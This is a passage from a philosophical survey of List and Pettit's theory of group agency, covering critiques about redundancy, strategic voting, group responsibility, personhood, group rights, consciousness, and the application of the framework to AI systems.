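Kurt Sylvan (2012), in *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, grants that group agents exist but argues that List and Pettit have not shown that talk of them is non-redundant. They argue from the fact that a group must often believe what few of its members personally believe. Sylvan replies that members can also have attitudes weaker than belief, and that the group's belief may depend on those attitudes in a simple way.

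After the vote, none of the workers believes that the company should give up the pay rise, but all of them may accept this claim for the company's purposes. They order the guard, tell the accountant to freeze wages, and cite the danger if anyone asks why. If the company's belief consists in this shared acceptance, its attitude to the sacrifice depends on the workers' attitudes to the sacrifice after all. Their votes on the premises would explain how they came to accept the claim, but would not be part of what the company's belief consists in. Sylvan notes that theories of this type are popular in the literature on joint belief and that List and Pettit never discuss them.

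List and Pettit replied to critics in 2012 that this reverses the order of explanation. A group can form a belief in many ways, and its members accept the belief for group purposes because the group has formed it. List and Pettit also treated redundancy as a matter of degree.

The point about order is weaker than it looks. A child uses the word "dog" for dogs because that is what the word means, yet its meaning may be nothing more than how people use it. Each worker could likewise accept the sacrifice because the company has decided on it, even if the company's belief consists in all of them accepting it. The point about degrees is more persuasive. Sylvan's translation is easy in a workshop of three, but in a company with forty thousand employees, most people have never heard of a given decision, and some who have heard of it ignore it. To say whose acceptance matters, one would have to mention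 people's positions and the authority that goes with them, and the pattern would be less neat.

Sylvan also argues that List and Pettit's claim about prediction is either false or uncontroversial. This seems right in a case as small as the company's. The nine premise votes and the rule predict the company's decision perfectly, and hardly anyone would insist that the three noes in the last column should be enough to predict it. That leaves the more modest practical claim that outsiders can seldom get hold of the votes and the rule, which is often true.

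### Members who vote strategically

So far the members have voted as they believe. Moen (2021) argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* that members often have reason to vote against their beliefs, and that the case for non-redundant group agents therefore fails.

If the three judges vote honestly on the premises, the court finds the defendant liable. But Judge 2, who believes there was a contract but no breach, thinks the defendant is not liable and can secure that verdict by voting that there was no contract. The court then rejects the contract by two votes to one. Judge 3 could do the same by voting that there was no breach. Moen calls members who care most about the conclusion outcome-oriented and members who care most about the premises reason-oriented, a distinction that comes from earlier work by Dietrich and List. His example is a tenure committee whose votes follow the same pattern as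 the judges'. Applied to the court, his results are as follows.

| What the judges vote on | All vote honestly | All care about the verdict | All care about the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Liability | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

The procedure affects the verdict if the judges vote honestly, but not if they vote strategically. In that case, the verdict depends on what the judges care about. Moen concludes that the judges' aims fully explain the verdict, without appeal to a group mind.

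The result for judges who vote on liability but care about the findings is less secure than the others. An honest vote gives "not liable", which obliges the court to give up its finding that there was a contract, its finding that there was a breach, or both. If it would give up both, Judge 2 gets the desired finding on the breach but not on the contract. Voting "liable" would give Judge 2 the desired finding on the contract but not on the breach, so Judge 2 has no clear reason to lie, and neither does Judge 3.

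Moen concedes that strategic voting leaves the court's judgments consistent, so it threatens the court's autonomy more than its ability to function as an agent. But it also means that the court's judgments do not supervene on the members' judgments on the agenda alone. Two courts whose judges hold the same beliefs and follow the same rule can reach different verdicts because the judges in one care more about the outcome. List and Pettit can add members' preferences and their expectations of one another to the supervenience base and remain individualists, but the members' beliefs would no longer be enough to work out the group's beliefs.

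Members might vote strategically, so List and Pettit devote a chapter of their book to incentive compatibility, which means arranging things so that honesty serves each member's own aims. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that when propositions are connected, every non-dictatorial procedure that always gives rational judgments and responds to the members' votes can be manipulated in some possible case. But this does no harm if no member wants to manipulate the procedure. Members have no reason to lie if, for each proposition they care about, the group's judgment depends only on their votes on that proposition, and extra support never turns a yes into a no.

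List and Pettit suggest two ways for a group to use this result. It can choose a procedure that suits what its members care about. Judges who care about the verdict would vote directly on liability, while judges who care about the findings would vote on the premises. Or the group can try to change what its members care about, ideally so that they simply prefer to be honest. For this, List and Pettit suggest a social ethos in which people approve of sincere voting and disapprove of manipulation, though they admit it is hard to see how to create one.

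Moen objects that when a group fits its procedure to its members' concerns, those concerns still determine the group's attitudes. This is partly right, but when judges who care about the findings vote on them honestly, the court still finds the defendant liable against the opinion of two of its three members. The group's view still differs from its members' views, even if the judges' beliefs and priorities can explain the difference. Moen also says that the ethos works only if members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval, and actually get it for honesty. He doubts that honesty earns approval, especially when a lie brings about what most members want.

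He does accept that if members preferred honesty for its own sake, the procedure would settle the group's view and the realists would be right. The dispute is therefore mostly about how people behave, and the answer probably varies between groups. Judge 2, for example, may have to publish reasons for denying that the contract is valid, despite believing that it is, and the false finding could be awkward in a later case about the same contract. Members of a committee that votes once, in secret, and then dissolves don't have these reasons to vote honestly.

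The objection also applies to the flexible procedures that Pettit favours, in which members discuss which judgment to revise. Moen regards such discussion as bargaining, which individual preferences alone can explain. But members who ask which revision best fits the group's earlier commitments are not bargaining, and whether they are sincere again depends on the particular group.

Strategic voting can also give a group false beliefs. Moen had raised this problem in *Redundant Group Agency*, and in his later article he imagines a political party with three members, all of whom believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose climate policies. The party will support such policies if it accepts three premises, one of which is that emissions cause warming. Not knowing how the others will vote, these two reject all three premises to be safe, so the party denies something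 every member believes. Moen argues that the intentional stance fails here, because the evidence was plain and nothing in the party's surroundings explains the mistake.

The stance still partly works. An outsider who takes the party to deny global warming will correctly predict that it opposes a carbon tax and gives that denial as its reason. But to explain why the party keeps this false belief despite plain evidence, or to predict when the party will give it up, the outsider has to look at what its members want.

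## Responsibility, personhood and control

List and Pettit use "control" in two senses. Relevant control is a group's control over its own actions, which it needs to be responsible for them. The control desideratum requires that a group leave each member in control of matters personal to that member. A church that decides for itself whether to sell a building, and also decides whom its members may marry, has relevant control but violates the control desideratum.

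### When is a group responsible?

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had very bad safety standards, yet no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the harm. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, calls this a responsibility gap, but warns that a gap alone does not justify blaming a group. If an unforeseeable crush of pedestrians injures people in a town centre, there may be nobody to blame, and blaming "the pedestrians" just to close the gap would be wishful thinking. To blame the ferry company, one has to show that it is the kind of thing that can be responsible.

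List and Pettit give three conditions for holding an agent responsible for a choice:

- Normative significance: the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- Judgmental capacity: the agent has the understanding and the access to evidence it needs to judge the value of its options.
- Relevant control: the agent has the control it needs to choose between them.

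A dog that bites a child is an agent but fails the second condition. A ferry company clearly meets the first condition whenever it decides how much to spend on safety. It can meet the second because a group can form judgments on any proposition its members put on the agenda, including "this risk to passengers is unacceptable". A company is also at least as well placed as a single person to find out the likely consequences of its choices.

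Some groups never put such propositions on the agenda. List and Pettit call this "a serious design fault", at least from society's point of view, but they propose to hold some of these groups responsible anyway. Parents do something similar when they treat teenagers as a little more mature than they are, hoping that they will become so. Members who know that their company will have to answer for its conduct have a reason to set up procedures for judging it. The legal scholar Paskalev (2011), in the review *Leviathans Welcome!*, finds this developmental rationale brilliant and thinks governments already apply it when they press industries to regulate themselves. The rationale is a good reason to fine a careless company, but it does not show that the company deserved blame at the time. List has since suggested dealing with the problem earlier, by licensing powerful groups only if they can show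 that they meet the conditions for responsibility, including the ability to make moral judgments.

Tuomela points out that List and Pettit assume without argument that the three conditions are jointly sufficient, and then rely on this when they attribute responsibility to groups. List's later chapter also treats sufficiency as an assumption. The assumption matters because some critics would add a fourth condition. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, argues that accountability requires conscious experience, so groups have no responsibility beyond that of their members. List and Pettit could answer that we blame people for what they understood and controlled, and seldom check how they felt about it. But a large part of what many people want from someone they blame is guilt, or at least the capacity for it, and a company can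 apologize but cannot feel guilty.

### Who controls what a group does?

The third condition causes the most trouble. Suppose a chemical company decides to empty its waste tanks into a river, and a driver opens the valve. Opening the valve is enough to pollute the river, so there seems to be nothing left for the company to control. Velasquez holds that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and this looks like a clear case.

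List and Pettit answer with programme explanation, an idea Pettit developed with the philosopher Frank Jackson. Suppose someone boils water in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. One molecule strikes the glass at the point where it gives way, but the water is so hot that, had that molecule missed, another would soon have done the same. The molecule produces the crack, and the temperature "programmes" for it by ensuring that some molecule or other will produce it. Both facts belong in an explanation of why the flask broke.

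The company is related to the driver roughly as the temperature is to the molecule. The company has one procedure for deciding what to do with waste and another for assigning somebody to do it. If this driver is ill, the company sends a different one. By maintaining these procedures, the company controls whether the river is polluted, although it acts only through its members. Unlike the molecule, the driver is an agent who could have refused, so List and Pettit hold both the driver and the company responsible. Paskalev thinks that lawyers will find such multi-level responsibility hard to accept.

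One could also object to the comparison because temperature does not itself strike the glass. Similarly, a group that only ensures that somebody will act may not cause anything. Szigeti argues in *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control* that non-causal control is no basis for attributing responsibility, and that defenders of collective responsibility have often relied on such control.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs, who commented on the book in 2012, proposed an alternative that avoids this problem. It uses an account of causation that List had developed with Peter Menzies to explain how mental states can cause actions. On this account, a cause is a difference-maker, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause is present and would not occur if it were absent. The river would have stayed clean if the company had decided against dumping, whereas if this particular driver had refused, another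 would have opened the valve. So the company's decision made the difference and is a cause in the full sense. List uses this account in *Group Responsibility* and describes it as subtly different from the book's.

Difference-making gives the company firmer control, but it lets the driver off too easily. The driver knowingly poisoned a river, yet the act made no difference because a replacement was available. Likewise, if five directors vote unanimously to dump the waste, no single director's vote makes a difference. List accepts that individuals need a more subtle test, and mentions one from legal theory, on which a person contributes to an outcome if their action was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for it. Any three of the directors' votes would have been enough, and each vote is necessary to some such trio, so all five directors contributed. The driver did too. It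 is a little awkward that groups and members now have to pass different tests, but the first is meant to establish whether the company was in control and the second to establish who took part.

Even the test for individuals can leave some of a group's responsibility unassigned to any member. List points out that a court voting on premises can reach a verdict that none of its judges accepts, as the three workers' company did over the pay rise. If people are responsible only for outcomes they voted for, no judge is responsible for such a verdict. The judges may still bear some responsibility for using the procedure or for carrying out the verdict. List distinguishes between those who enact a group's decisions, those who authorise them and those who design the organisation, and he sees no reason to expect that their shares of responsibility will always add up to the group's.

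### Leaving members in control of their own affairs

A group with this much control over what its members do can also threaten their freedom. The control desideratum limits that control by assigning each member a personal sphere of propositions on which the group must adopt that member's attitude, positive or negative, whatever everyone else thinks. O'Madagain describes this as a veto, but it is stronger, because a veto can only block a decision.

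Suppose the housing co-operative lets each household decide about pets and fittings in its own flat. Ana wants a dog, and would like Ben next door to put a gate on their shared balcony. Ben wants neither a dog nor a gate. All the households agree that if Ana keeps a dog, Ben should fit a gate.

| | Ana keeps a dog | Ben fits a gate | If Ana keeps a dog, Ben fits a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
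| Ben | No | No | Yes |
| Co-operative | Yes (Ana decides) | No (Ben decides) | Yes (everyone agrees) |

The co-operative is inconsistent even though Ana and Ben are each consistent. The book's general result is that no aggregation function satisfies robust group rationality, the control desideratum and unanimity preservation, which requires the group to adopt any attitude that all its members share. The result requires minimal assumptions, including that at least two members have personal spheres and that the propositions are suitably connected.

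It descends from the liberal paradox, which the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If Prude may decide between reading it and nobody reading it, the social ranking must put nobody reading it above Prude reading it. If Lewd may likewise decide between reading it and nobody reading it, the ranking must put Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the social ranking is circular.

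The co-operative could escape the problem by giving up unanimity preservation. List and Pettit can hardly object in principle, since premise-based voting already lets a company make a sacrifice that all its workers oppose. But here the result would be a dog on the balcony and no gate, which nobody wanted. It would be better if Ben treated the dog as Ana's business and then reconsidered the gate, or if the co-operative assigned rights only over matters that don't affect one another. Neighbours often manage the first, but the second is hard in a building with shared balconies.

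Paskalev finds this the least satisfying part of the book. He argues that the idea of a protected private sphere is as old as the French Revolution and gives little guidance in a dispute such as the one over the Danish cartoons of Muhammad, where people disagree about whose sphere is at stake. He adds that List and Pettit's practical suggestions, such as a suitable organisational culture and making the group accountable, concern members' control over the group when it acts within its own sphere and don't address the member's own sphere.

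The second complaint is largely right. A state can be fully accountable to its voters and still ban a minority's religion. Pettit's wider political theory explains the emphasis on accountability. In that theory, a person is free if nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their affairs, and accountability makes interference less arbitrary. But accepting that theory changes the desideratum, which as stated gives each member the last word on certain questions and does not mention accountability.

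### What makes something a person?

List and Pettit prefer what they call a performative conception of personhood, which they trace to Hobbes. On this conception, a person is a being that can make commitments to others and be answerable for them, whereas many philosophers have defined a person by an inner nature, such as reason or consciousness. A person, on their view, tells others what it thinks and intends, speaks with authority about this, and lives up to the expectations it creates. *Groups with minds of their own making*, in discussing Pettit's view, describes the outward side of personhood as the ability to "speak for oneself" and the inward side as the capacity to make up one's mind, which requires some control over how one forms and revises one's attitudes.

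The cylinder-righting robot is an agent but not a person, since it can't promise to leave a cylinder alone. A company can sign a contract, tell its suppliers when it will pay, and answer in court if it doesn't. To do this, it needs a spokesperson whose word binds it and procedures that stop it from later denying what it promised. A well-organised group has both, so it is a person on the performative conception.

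O'Madagain objects that List and Pettit's performative conception of personhood leaves out half of the tradition. They quote John Locke's definition of a person as an intelligent agent capable of a law, and of happiness and misery, but use only the part about law. Only a conscious being can be happy or miserable. O'Madagain also cites Harry Frankfurt's remark that the concept of a person is meant to capture the attributes that concern us most humanely in ourselves. A being without consciousness cannot suffer, have a sense of dignity or enjoy a fulfilling relationship. When we call a group happy, we mean that its members are. O'Madagain therefore wants to require consciousness for personhood and deny that groups are persons. He also complains that List and Pettit's main reason for adopting the performative conception is that it suits their theory.

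Part of this dispute is about the word "person", since List and Pettit accept that groups are not conscious and O'Madagain accepts that groups can sign contracts. Still, the word matters because constitutions and declarations of rights often give rights to "persons" without specifying whether the term covers only human beings.

### Which rights should groups have?

List and Pettit do not think that group persons should have the same rights as human persons. They are normative individualists, who judge social arrangements by the interests of individual humans or other sentient beings. A company should therefore have a right only if this benefits individuals, whether members or outsiders. The right to own property and make contracts easily meets this test, because firms and universities could do little for anybody without it. A right to vote would not meet it, since anyone with enough money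 could found more companies and outvote human voters.

O'Madagain doubts that such limits can be principled once groups are persons. His main example is *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court lifted limits on corporate spending on political advertising. List and Pettit justify giving groups fewer rights by pointing to groups' wealth, networks of dependants, unlimited lifespans and freedom from anxiety. O'Madagain objects that some humans are very rich or have huge networks, and psychopaths feel little anxiety, yet nobody thinks these people should have fewer rights. He adds that denying rights to groups merely for having many bodies would be arbitrary. List and Pettit also argue that most people with a vote would not want to extend rights to groups. O'Madagain replies that most people with a vote once kept rights from women and African Americans, and that courts, not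 voters, extended rights to corporations in the United States.

He is right about the appeal to voters. His argument about wealth and lifespan is less damaging. Those features explain why corporate rights may be dangerous, but the reason for treating groups differently is that only individuals' interests count in their own right. List makes this clearer by distinguishing non-derivative rights, which come from the holder's own moral status, from derivative rights, which serve something else that matters, as a doctor's right to prescribe drugs serves patients. A billionaire's right to speak is non-derivative, so it doesn't depend on whether it benefits society. Groups can have only derivative rights, so the question about *Citizens United* is whether corporate political spending benefits human society, which List thinks is at least contentious.

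Briggs challenged the premise that only individuals' interests count. A group has goals, and events can further or frustrate them, so it seems to have interests. If a court dissolves a charity, for example, it ends the charity's projects as well as disappointing its supporters. List and Pettit's functional account of agency makes it hard for them to deny that groups have interests in this thin sense. But they can accept this and still hold that such interests don't matter morally in themselves. If they did, List observes, agency alone would be enough for moral concern, and we would have to extend that concern to British Petroleum and self-driving cars. Requiring moral agency instead would include corporations but exclude the great apes. List concludes that an entity matters for its own sake only if it has at least the potential for phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something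 it is like to be that entity.

Like O'Madagain, List holds that who matters morally depends on consciousness, but they disagree about whether personhood does too. O'Madagain's use of "person" is safer where the law automatically gives persons rights, while List's prevents a company from escaping its obligations by pointing out that it has no feelings.

### Could a group be conscious?

The case for limited corporate rights now depends on groups not being conscious. The book takes this for granted, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. It is a large system that takes in information and responds to it in complicated ways, and a materialist needs a reason to say that only brains can do this consciously.

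In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) gives a tentative reason to think that group agents are not conscious. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system combines information across its parts. As he explains in *Group Responsibility*, consciousness seems to occur only in systems with massive internal feedback, such as the human cortex. The emails and meetings that connect people in an organisation provide very little feedback by comparison. He allows that a vast population in which each person played the part of one neuron might be different, but regards this as science fiction.

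*What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate information in the required way. List accepts the neuron case, so the disagreement is mainly about how far real groups are from it. His article gives the limit on group rights a basis that O'Madagain's examples of rich and long-lived humans do not challenge, but it also makes that limit depend on a disputed theory of consciousness. If a group turned out to be sentient, normative individualism would give List and Pettit a reason to count its interests too.

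### Artificial agents

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) applies the same framework to AI systems. List thinks some of these systems already meet its three conditions of agency and argues that, under certain conditions, they might also be responsible and hold limited rights. In *Group Responsibility* he restates the conditions for responsibility as moral agency, relevant information and free choice, and sees no conceptual reason why future robots could not meet them. A stronger moral status would again require consciousness, which he considers very hypothetical for AI. He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if their makers design them to be moral agents or someone else takes on the liability. Da Silva (2022) disputes this condition in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*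 (Fourie 2026) uses List's definition of agency and his realism about firms and states to support the category of collective agents. The typology classes agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. It treats the legal agency of corporations as conventional, their moral agency as contested, and either kind of agency for an individual AI system as controversial. Fourie thinks List concentrates too much on moral agency, since an AI system's actions could have legal consequences even if it never met the conditions for moral responsibility.
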